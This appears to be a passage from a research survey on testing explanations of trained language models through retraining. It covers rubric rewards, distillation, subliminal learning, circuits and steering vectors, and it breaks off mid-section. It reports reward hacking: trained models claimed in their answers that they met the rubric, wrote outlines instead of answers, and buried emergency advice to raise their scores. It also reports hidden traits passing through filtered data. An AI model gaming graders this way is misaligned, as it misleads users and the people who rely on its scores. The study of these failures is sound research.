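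The same experiment shows how little of a question-specific rubric a model can learn. With the rubric in its system prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, higher than the trained models ever scored without it. A rubric for a single question works like an answer key. A model that must answer new questions without a rubric can learn only the habits that many rubrics reward, such as covering more points. An explanation of a reward model has to state those habits directly.

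To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to its base model. The panel's three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the base model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

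The likely reason is that most criteria reward including something. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including facts, disclaimers or formatting, while 8.6% rewarded correctness or leaving something out. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

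The judges without the rubric weren't entirely neutral. Their instructions asked them to rate conciseness separately, count false claims, and prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. This probably increased their preference for the base model. Each configuration also had only one training run, and the link between presence criteria and false claims is a correlation.

### The same criteria, combined differently

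*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but attributes much of it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether the response clearly states that the user needs emergency care. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

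In one case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the reply shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in text. In another case, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and had the judge score them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about the size of the change from a harmless paraphrase. A model could therefore gain reward by dropping the key advice and adding a medical term. A tester can score the same edited answers with the original reward model and with the rubric meant to explain it. If deleting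 the key advice greatly lowers the reward model's score but barely changes the rubric's, the two will probably teach different behavior.

The table shows what happened when the researchers changed one part of the training at a time. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
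| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, each of which must hold in full | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length alone didn't cause the drop. A strong KL penalty restored appropriateness, but only by keeping the model from learning much. A judge from another model family ranked the methods in nearly the same order. A model trained to imitate responses from the same rubric dataset scored 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, so the data didn't cause the drop either.

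Changing how the criteria were combined did help. ProRubric, the paper's own method, sorts the checklist's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a condition for failure, and a response gets a group's weight only if it meets everything in that group. This raised appropriateness by 10.8 points compared with the weighted sum, without reducing coverage.

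To see how grouping works in the sore-neck rubric, suppose the posture advice and the warning form one group with a weight of 9 + 5 = 14, and the tip about calling forms another with a weight of 6. The response with the tip but no warning now fails the larger group and scores 6/20, or 0.30. The response with the warning but no tip scores 14/20, or 0.70. Under the weighted sum, the first response scored higher.

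Not every criterion in a group has to hold, since a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group scored 36.3. Judging the original checklist with a single rating worked equally well. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns a fixed amount of reward by itself.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics leave out important failures, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* emphasizes the weighted sum used to combine the criteria. Both are probably partly right. In medicine, regrouping the criteria without changing a word recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, so the rule for combining them clearly matters. But even ProRubric recovered only 38% of the loss, and missing criteria may explain some of the rest, because unrequested material could still earn reward. In science, regrouping the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the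 wording mattered more there. In writing, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and two judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model to the untrained one, though the researchers don't know why writing improved.

The earlier example of a capped score suggested that two explanations with the same criteria and weights can produce quite different models, and the medical results confirm this in actual training runs.

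### Answers that claim to comply

Wang, Shi and colleagues found a cruder form of reward hacking when they trained models on science rubrics. They gave a larger model the rubric, told it to maximize its score without mentioning the rubric, and trained a smaller model to imitate its answers. They then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-32B as the judge.

By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of responses for claims that they were correct or met the rubric. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the model described a derivation and said that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks. A second model, trained differently, wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

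The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses on the same rubric, this time with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Since only the instructions had changed, the original ones must have let the judge credit claims as if they were content. The high scores also weakened the training signal. For 41.2% of prompts, all eight responses had received full marks, so the rubric score gave the algorithm no basis for favoring one over another.

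In a separate run, Wang, Shi and colleagues no longer told the larger model to maximize the score. The smaller model learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions, such as to provide a quantitative example, without giving the example itself. The judge gave this response 30 out of 30 points. A rule for detecting lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of responses late in training, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

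The second model in the physics example began with on-policy distillation from a teacher that could see the rubric, then trained on the same rubrics with the same judge. The keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and its average score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. Only flagged responses went back to the judge, so this small drop doesn't show how the rest would have scored under the stricter instructions. Whether a judge's weakness affects the result can therefore depend on the starting model. But first training the model to imitate rubric-guided answers changes the starting point and may teach it habits that aren't in the explanation.

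Not every rubric reward teaches this habit of claiming compliance. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, one model claimed compliance in 56 of 541 responses on one test and 228 of 1,200 on another. A second model, trained with the same algorithm on a different rubric reward, made only one such claim in 541 responses on the first test. A keyword search for such claims is easy enough to run on every arm.

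### What each failure implies for an explanation

Retraining on a faithful rubric should reproduce any faults the original model developed in training, so long-winded or inaccurate answers don't by themselves count against the rubric. When the retrained model differs from the original, the failures above help locate the problem.

Suppose the retrained model accepts false premises as often as the original but also invents sources, which the original doesn't. If strong judges agree that its answers satisfy the rubric, but the reward model scores them low, the rubric probably lacks a criterion. The reward model may penalize invented sources, and the tester may have missed this because the base model rarely invented any. The next explanation should be based on data that includes the retrained model's responses.

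If the retrained model sounds confident even when it corrects a premise, while the original becomes tentative, the rule for combining criteria may be wrong. A weighted sum gives credit for confidence in any answer, but the reward model may give credit for it only in answers that accept the premise. The tester can check this without training by rescoring the existing responses, with credit for confidence only when the answer accepts the premise. If the new scores are closer to the reward model's than the weighted sum's were, the criteria can stay and only the rule needs to change.

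A third possibility is that the retrained model says it is confident and then gives a hedged answer. If stronger judges reject the credit that the training judge gave, the training judge may have misapplied a correct criterion. The tester should then keep the criterion, improve the judge or its instructions, and train again. Rewriting the explanation to suit a weak judge would make it partly a description of that judge's errors.

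## Training a student from a teacher's explanations

Before rubrics were used as rewards, researchers were already judging explanations by what a new model could learn from them. A trained model, the teacher, explains its individual decisions, for example by highlighting the words that led it to call a movie review negative. A second model, the student, trains using those explanations. Researchers then rate the explanations by how well the student predicts the teacher's decisions on new inputs.

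### Simulation accuracy

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, define simulation accuracy as the share of new inputs on which the student gives the same answer as the teacher:

A(S, T) = E[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}]

Here f_S(x) and f_T(x) are the student's and the teacher's answers to input x, and 1{…} is 1 if they match and 0 if not. One student trains on inputs and the teacher's answers, and another also gets an explanation of each answer. The value of the explanations is the second student's simulation accuracy minus the first's. Simulation accuracy doesn't depend on the true answers, so it falls when a student corrects one of the teacher's mistakes.

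Neither student sees explanations during the test, because an explanation can give the answer away. For example, a useless explainer could highlight the first word of every review the teacher calls negative and the second word of every other review. A student that saw those highlights during the test could score 100% without knowing how the teacher decides. The highlights add nothing in training, because the student already has the teacher's answers. An explanation in a retrained model's prompt could also give answers away, so a tester should measure the model without it.

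A list of all the teacher's weights would also produce a perfect student. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allow only human-readable explanations, and they use students with different architectures, which can't simply copy the weights.

They compared seven methods of highlighting words, most of which shared less than 30% of their top choices with one another. Students learned most from attention (how much weight the teacher's network puts on each word) and integrated gradients. They learned least from simple gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model around each decision. The rankings were broadly similar across types of student.

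How much an explanation helps also depends on how the student uses it. In one experiment, people labeled movie reviews and highlighted the passages that supported each label. A student trained on 600 reviews without highlights reached 75.5% accuracy. Training the student's attention to fall on the highlighted words raised this to 81.5%, about what a student without highlights reached with 1,200 reviews. Training the student to predict the highlights as a second task gave 75.2%. Both methods used the same highlights, so a tester who had tried only the second would have concluded that the highlights didn't help.

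In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) used this measure as a training goal, adjusting the explainer according to how well its student simulated the teacher. Students trained with the learned explanations did better than students trained with standard ones. People also found the learned explanations closer to their own reasons. Any explanation fitted to a training result, including these, needs a fresh test, preferably with a new kind of student.

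In both studies, the students also saw the teacher's answers, so the gain measures what an explanation adds to those answers. An explanation that would teach little by itself could still produce a large gain, and a complete explanation could produce almost none if the answers had already taught the student everything.

### Training on heatmaps alone

Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, come closer to training on the explanation alone. Their teacher and student are image classifiers, and the explanations are heatmaps that show how much each pixel counted for or against a class. The student trains to make its heatmaps match the teacher's. The most successful method for producing the heatmaps, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's score for a class and divides it backward through the layers until each pixel has a share.

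In one task, the classifier had to name an object, and each kind of object always appeared against the same kind of background in the training images. The teacher received those images with the backgrounds replaced by noise, so it had to use the object, while the student received the original images. The table shows the accuracy of students trained in three ways.

| Training | Same backgrounds | New backgrounds | Swapped backgrounds |
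|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 73.4% | 20.6% | 9.8% |
| The teacher's outputs | 84.7% | 60.7% | 52.4% |
| The teacher's heatmaps | 73.6% | 71.0% | 69.2% |
| Teacher, for comparison | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

On familiar backgrounds, the student trained on the teacher's outputs was 13 points more accurate than the teacher, probably because it also used the background. This is a problem if the goal is to copy the teacher, as the other two columns show. The student trained on heatmaps stayed within about 2 points of the teacher's accuracy in every column.

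Even here, the student received more than the explanations. Bassi and colleagues copied the teacher's last layer into the student and froze it. In a harder experiment with dog photographs, they trained the last layer on the teacher's outputs instead. The heatmaps are also computed from the teacher's scores, so they carry some information about its answers. The results are accuracies, so they don't show whether the student made the same mistakes as the teacher.

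Students trained on heatmaps from two simpler, gradient-based methods scored below 30% even on familiar backgrounds. Bassi and colleagues attribute this to noise that kept the training from converging, so the low scores don't show that the heatmaps misrepresented the teacher.

### Helping a judge and training a student

Training a student takes much more work than asking a language model to read an explanation and predict what the teacher will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tried both with teachers that answer questions about a passage. They gave a judge, GPT-5-mini, a teacher's answer to one question, with or without an explanation of that answer, and asked the judge to predict the teacher's answer to another question about the same passage. Separately, they trained small students on the teacher's answers, with or without its explanations. The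 table shows the gain from each kind of explanation when the teacher was Llama-3-8B, in percentage points of exact matches with its answers.

| Explanation | Judge's gain | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +15.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | −1.0 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | −1.0 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +0.5 |
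| Influential text, reworded by another model | +1.7 | −0.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 |

Hong and Roth calculated a rank correlation between the two kinds of gain for each explanation type, over three models and two measures of accuracy. The correlation was most strongly positive for step-by-step reasoning. From the gains they report, the correlations are about +0.6 for single words, −0.1 for a sentence with a word, and −0.3 for sentences. These figures are rough because each is based on only six points, so the sizes of the gains are more informative. Quoting the most influential sentence helped the judge a good deal with all three models but barely helped the students.

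The likely reason is that the judge's prompt didn't include the passage, which the students had, so a quoted sentence gave the judge facts it could use to answer the second question. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised the judge's score by 4.5 points for Llama.

Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning also came from information about the passage. When Hong and Roth gave the judge another model's reasoning, the judge still got 79% to 98% of the gain it got from the target model's own reasoning. A tester can use the same control by training a second student on an explanation of a different model. If that student matches the original model almost as closely as the student trained on the original model's explanation, that explanation probably describes the task more than the model.

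### Rubrics drawn from the teacher's answers

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, replace explanations of single decisions with rubrics. Their method is for teachers that return only text, which rules out training the student on the teacher's token probabilities. It repeats these steps for each training prompt:

1. The teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight.
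2. A language model called the Rubricator compares the two sets and writes 4 to 12 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5. It favors qualities that the teacher's answers usually have and the student's usually lack.
3. Another model, the Verifier, marks each student answer yes or no on each criterion. It doesn't see the teacher's answers or know who wrote the one it is marking.
4. The usual weighted score becomes the reward, and GRPO updates the student.

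One problem is to find a number n such that n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. No such n exists, because the expression is always odd. One student answer factored the expression correctly but never noticed that it was odd, and it met criteria worth 17 of 22 points, or 0.77. Another made up a derivation, guessed 337, and earned only the 5 points for stating a final answer, or 0.23. When a judge gave each answer a single overall score, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

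In the main comparison, the student was Qwen3-4B and the teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B. Across four mathematics competitions, the student's average accuracy was 15.6% before training, and the teacher's was 56.5%. Training on the rubrics raised the student's accuracy to 45.9%, while training on the teacher's token probabilities raised it to 32.8%. Applied to accuracy, the recovery score is the share of the gap between student and teacher that training closed. It is (45.9 − 15.6)/(56.5 − 15.6), or 74.1%, for the rubrics and 42.1% for the probabilities.

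This is a strong result for teaching mathematics but much weaker evidence that the rubrics explain the teacher. The Rubricator writes a new rubric for each prompt in response to the student's current answers, so there is no single explanation to assess. Like other question-specific rubrics, these can also reveal much of the answer.

The teacher also serves as both Rubricator and Verifier, so its knowledge reaches the student through the grading as well as the criteria. Another experiment, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, suggests how much the grading matters. On the 2024 AIME, one of the competitions, the full method raised the student's score from 24.2% to 65.0%. Rubrics that GPT-5.2 wrote from the question alone raised it to 60.8%, and overall scores from GPT-5.2 with no rubric raised it to 62.5%. About 90% of the gain therefore didn't require comparing the teacher's answers with the student's.

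Accuracy can also rise while the student's text becomes less like the teacher's. Between steps 50 and 250, accuracy on one set of AIME answers rose from 43.8% to 63.3%, while the average log-probability that the teacher gave each token of the student's answers fell from −0.335 to −0.430, or from a typical probability of about 72% to 65%. The untrained student's average was −0.421, so by this measure the student ended no closer to the teacher than it began. A coarser measure, based on the teacher's 24 most likely tokens, hardly changed.

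The method instructs the Rubricator not to reward copying the teacher's wording or approach, so none of this is a flaw in it. To test fidelity, a researcher would fix one rubric for all prompts, use a different model as the judge, and look at problems the teacher gets wrong. An unusual mistake shared by both models is better evidence that one learned from the other than a shared correct answer, which they could reach independently.

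### Subliminal learning

A student can also learn things from a teacher that no explanation mentions. In subliminal learning, first described by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers, train the student on the rest, and ask it for its favorite animal. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, students trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before training.

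More complex traits can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences gave French answers to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names.

In Cloud and colleagues' work, the preference for owls passed only between models built on the same base model. Later results show some transfer between different base models, but much less. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student named them in a few percent, up from zero.

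*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The prompt about cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student built on the same model can match those numbers by shifting its own activity in the same direction, which also gives it a liking for cats. In a different model, that direction affects the numbers less reliably.

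The experiment most relevant to written explanations is in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), where GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased ordinary sentences unrelated to animals while a system prompt told it to love dolphins. A judge rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any that hinted at dolphins. A new copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effect was still 18 points when every original sentence insulted dolphins. For eagles it was 11 to 13 points, but for three other animals it was under 4, and for owls it wasn't statistically significant.

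It is uncertain how much of this would happen in an ordinary training run. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt it had seen in training but only 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Still, many testers will use LoRA to save money, and companies that offer fine-tuning as a service may not disclose how they do it.

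A judge's scores can also pass on its traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students to write made-up words or numbers. A judge built on the same base model, and made to love a particular animal, scored the results. The students saw only the scores, yet their preferences moved toward the judge's animal in 17 of 48 setups. The effects were small, and they detected none with judges from another model family. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) report similar effects from labels that only mark one output as better than another. Judges in both studies scored each output by how likely they were to write it themselves, so the risk may be smaller with a judge that applies written criteria.

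### When the original model writes the training data

A tester may prefer training examples to a judge, because fine-tuning on examples is simpler than reinforcement learning. The obvious way to get examples is to give the original model the explanation and ask for answers that follow it. But the retrained model usually starts from the same base model as the original, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base.

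Suppose the explanation is only "Prefer answers with bulleted lists," but the original model is sycophantic. The model writes 10,000 bulleted answers to harmless questions. If a second model trained on those answers starts to accept false premises, the tester may conclude that rewarding lists leads to sycophancy, when the behavior came from the original model's choice of words. Removing sycophantic answers from the data is sensible, but the dolphin experiment shows that a trait can survive careful filtering.

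A safer method is to have the base model write the examples, with the explanation in its prompt. The base model never received the training signal, so it can't pass on anything learned from it. Hidden effects are still possible, as the cat-loving teachers show, but their only new source is the explanation, which is what the tester wants to measure. Dubiński and colleagues used the base model as a writer in one control. A student trained on answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at that task, while a student trained on the base model's answers to the same questions stayed at 26.6%.

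If the base model can't follow the explanation well enough, a model from another family can write the examples. Its examples will also reflect its own habits, so it should write the examples for the generic arm too.

Sometimes only the original model can answer the questions, for example because they require a skill it learned in training. The tester then needs another arm, in which the original model answers the same questions without the explanation. This arm's result replaces the generic rubric's result in the adjusted recovery score, so only a change beyond that result counts in the explanation's favor.

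A short explanation that the original model writes about itself is probably less dangerous than thousands of examples, because one sentence leaves little room for a hidden pattern. Thousands of question-specific rubrics leave much more room. A person can reword a short explanation to remove such a pattern, but the original model shouldn't do the rewording, because it could put the pattern back. The original model shouldn't be the judge either, and a model from another family is a better choice.

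Finally, the tester can train a model from another family on the same examples. If the explanation's stated content causes the change, that model should change too, provided it can learn the behavior. A change that appears only in models built on the original base suggests that something in the data other than the stated content is causing it.

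## Rebuilding a trained model from circuits or steering vectors

An explanation can also claim a mechanism, for example that training taught a few components to copy the user's belief into the answer. A judge can't check such a claim by scoring responses, so researchers rebuild part of the model from the claimed mechanism and measure how much of the trained behavior they recover.

### Circuits, replacement models and steering vectors

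A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Activations are the numbers these parts compute and pass on.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one behavior. The best-known example completes sentences such as "After Anna and Ben ate, Ben gave the bill to" with "Anna". The published circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, and others copy the other name.

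A sparse replacement model replaces a part of the network that is too hard to interpret directly. One type, the transcoder, learns to reproduce an MLP's output using thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Texas" feature in a replacement model became active before the answer, "Austin".

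A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers, v, that someone adds to a layer's activations h:

h′ = h + v

The same v usually applies to every prompt and token. One vector might make a model more likely to check its calculations, for example.

Researchers use these in three procedures, which differ in what they train:

| Procedure | What training changes | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in a readable component and measure the lost performance | The new component, if it needs training | The rest of the original model |
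| Train only a small part | One vector per layer, or the weights in a claimed circuit | The rest of the base model |
| Train a network restricted to the claimed circuit | A new network, or weights added to an old one | Only the layout of the circuit, if the network is new |

### Swapping in programs and sentences

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention heads with short Python programs. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of which tokens a head attends to and asked for a program that predicts this pattern from the text alone. They then replaced the heads, starting with those whose patterns the programs matched best. In the best case, replacing a quarter of a model's heads raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 16%.

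As a control, some heads were given programs from the wrong category, such as a program about syntax in a head that attends to the first token. This raised perplexity by more than 1,000% after 5% to 10% of the heads had been replaced. A second control, switching heads off, did more damage than the right programs in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or switched off, so the first heads replaced there probably contributed little. The programs specify only which tokens a head attends to, and the trained weights still determine what it copies from them.

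Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, came closer to using written explanations alone. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features on one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and used a language model to write a one-sentence explanation of each feature. They then gave Llama 3 8B the explanations and a passage of text, used it to estimate how active each feature should be, and replaced the real values with these estimates.

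The result was about as bad as setting the MLP's output to zero. Using the transcoder with its real feature values had already raised the model's prediction error to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. Estimating every feature from its explanation raised the error further, to that of a checkpoint trained on 10% to 15%.

The sentences failed mainly because they were too vague about when a feature should be inactive. Only 32 features are active at a time, so even a reader who correctly rejects 99% of the inactive ones would wrongly switch on more than 300. The actual reader rejected around 80%, which means about 6,500 were wrongly switched on. Paulo and Belrose reduced these errors by rescaling the estimates to match the real distribution of values, but that also removed many correct activations.

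### The independence problem

The transcoder did better than the sentences partly because Paulo and Belrose had trained it to reproduce the MLP. Its success shows that it contains enough information to imitate the MLP on ordinary text, but not that anyone's description of its features is right or would be enough to rebuild them.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, examine a method from Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of a language model, a verbalizer that turns an activation into a short English description and a reconstructor that turns the description back into an activation. The two are trained together, and the verbalizer is rewarded when the reconstruction is close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

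Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score measures whether a description identifies an activation, which a false description can also do. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a text about rivers" whenever the model is about to accept a false premise. If the reconstructor has learned the same association, it recovers the right activation and the description counts as a success. Anthropic's training discourages associations like this by starting from ordinary summaries and penalizing departures from that style. This keeps the text readable, but the score does not measure whether the text is true.

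A retraining test avoids this particular problem if the judge and the new model don't share the code. They would take the sentence about rivers literally, so the new model would learn nothing about premises.

Interventions on the original model are also a more independent check. In the Dallas example, the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Although the features came from the replacement model, Claude itself produced the answer, so a badly wrong account of the features would probably have predicted a different one. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this reduces the dependence on the replacement model without removing it.

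### Replacement models and paraphrases

A replacement model fitted to ordinary text may also fail on slightly different text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) paraphrased sentences and checked whether the same features stayed active. In their opening example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture". After a slight rewording, the main features are about workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on them would approve the request.

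One test compared the 20 most active features before and after each change in wording. In a replacement model of GPT-2, at most about 11 of the 20 remained after one word was swapped for a synonym, averaged over layers, and about 5 remained after a full paraphrase. A GPT-2 transcoder kept about 18 after a synonym swap and about 14 after a full paraphrase. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

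To get a guarantee instead of a sample, Ladner and Althoff used formal verification, which proves a bound for every point in a region:

|original(h) − replacement(h)| ≤ δ for every activation h in the region

The region surrounds the activations that a sentence and its paraphrases produce, and the bound applies to each number in the output. Like the earlier bound on two rewards that never differ by more than ε, this one covers untested cases. In GPT-2, the gap was larger in later layers. Training a replacement to account for the bound cut the proven δ at one layer by about 90%, but the proof still guaranteed only 2 or 3 of the 20 main features.

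These proofs cover one layer at a time because current methods can't follow the whole region through a full language model. A small δ shows only that the replacement computes nearly the same output, so the labels on its features could still be wrong.

### Rebuilding reasoning with steering vectors

Thinking models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether training teaches such models new skills or mainly when to use skills the base model already has. They rebuilt the effect in four steps:

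1. They sorted sentences from a thinking model's reasoning into about 15 categories, according to what each sentence does, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, they fitted a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to continue as the thinking model did. They also fitted one general vector, the bias vector, to randomly chosen reasoning.
3. While the base model wrote an answer, the thinking model read along and determined which category should come next.
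4. They added that category's vector at several strengths and kept the resulting token that the thinking model found most likely.

The base model's weights never changed. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems. QwQ-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning, while the other thinking models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Steered | Thinking | Gap recovered |
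|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3% |

The 91% is the best case, and steering recovered almost none of the gain where training had helped most. The same base model scored 63.4% in one comparison and 59.4% in another, so differences of a few points mean little.

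Venhoff and colleagues ran three controls on the best case. The bias vector alone reached 76.8%. Adding the category vectors at random, without guidance from the thinking model, gave 77.8%, and replacing them with random vectors gave 77.2%. The full method reached 84.4%, so the specific vectors and their timing both matter. But the bias vector alone recovers 58% of the gap. If it serves as the generic arm, adjusted recovery is (84.4 − 76.8)/(86.4 − 76.8), or 0.79.

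These results are good evidence that the larger base models can already perform many of the reasoning steps. They are weaker evidence about what training taught, because the thinking model selected the category at each step and helped select the words. "Training teaches when to reason" is a plausible summary, but nobody tested it by writing down a rule for when to reason and training a new model on that rule.

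### One vector per layer

Other groups have removed the thinking model from the final system. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained language models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. They then froze the base model and trained one vector per chosen layer to imitate the model trained with reinforcement learning. On most tasks, the vectors recovered more than 85% of the improvement from that training.

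The vectors did much worse when the teacher had not learned through reinforcement learning, which fits the difference between QwQ-32B and the imitators. They also did badly near the model's output, where few layers remain to turn a constant push into different effects in different contexts. When Cai and colleagues let the strength of the push vary by token, the vectors near the output did better.

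More than one set of steering vectors can work. On a science benchmark, Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first set reached 67.5% accuracy by itself and the eighth reached 62.0%. If such different directions produce similar accuracy, recovering the accuracy can't show which of them the original training used.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors directly on the reward for correct mathematics answers, without a trained model to imitate. One vector in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training. The vector mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave the base model about 75% of the vector's gain.

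Researchers explaining reasoning training should run this control, because a single opening word produced an improvement that could be mistaken for a new skill. But the opening word doesn't account for all of the improvement from training. The vector for the second-to-last layer produced a larger gain and also favored words that continue a calculation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap.

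The same approach works on models that generate images. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) fitted constant vectors to the outputs of six trained image models and recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of their gains in reward. For one model, the vectors contained 0.29 million numbers, while the original training had added 18.8 million weights.

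They also compared individual cases, which is more convincing than comparing averages. On a test of whether images show the requested combination of objects, the steered model solved 91.4% of the cases that the trained model solved and the base model failed. The trained model itself solved 93.3% of those cases when it started from different random noise, so the steered model matched the trained model's successes almost as well as a second run of the trained model did.

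The most obvious way to describe the change inside the model is to average the difference between the trained and base models' activations. Adding that average to the base model did much worse, recovering only 12% to 79% of the gains. On a task of rendering text in images, nearly all the benefit of the fitted vectors came from directions that the average missed. Recovering little with an average difference therefore doesn't show that no constant vector would work.

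A vector can be small without being an explanation. One that raised the acceptance of false premises from 20% to 62% would reproduce the behavior, but readers couldn't tell from it what the reward model favors. Someone would still have to describe the vector in words and test that description separately.

### Choosing between circuits

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well the model keeps its original output when they replace the signals from everything outside the circuit with activations from another prompt, averages over many prompts, or zeros. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that this score can be higher for the worse of two circuits.

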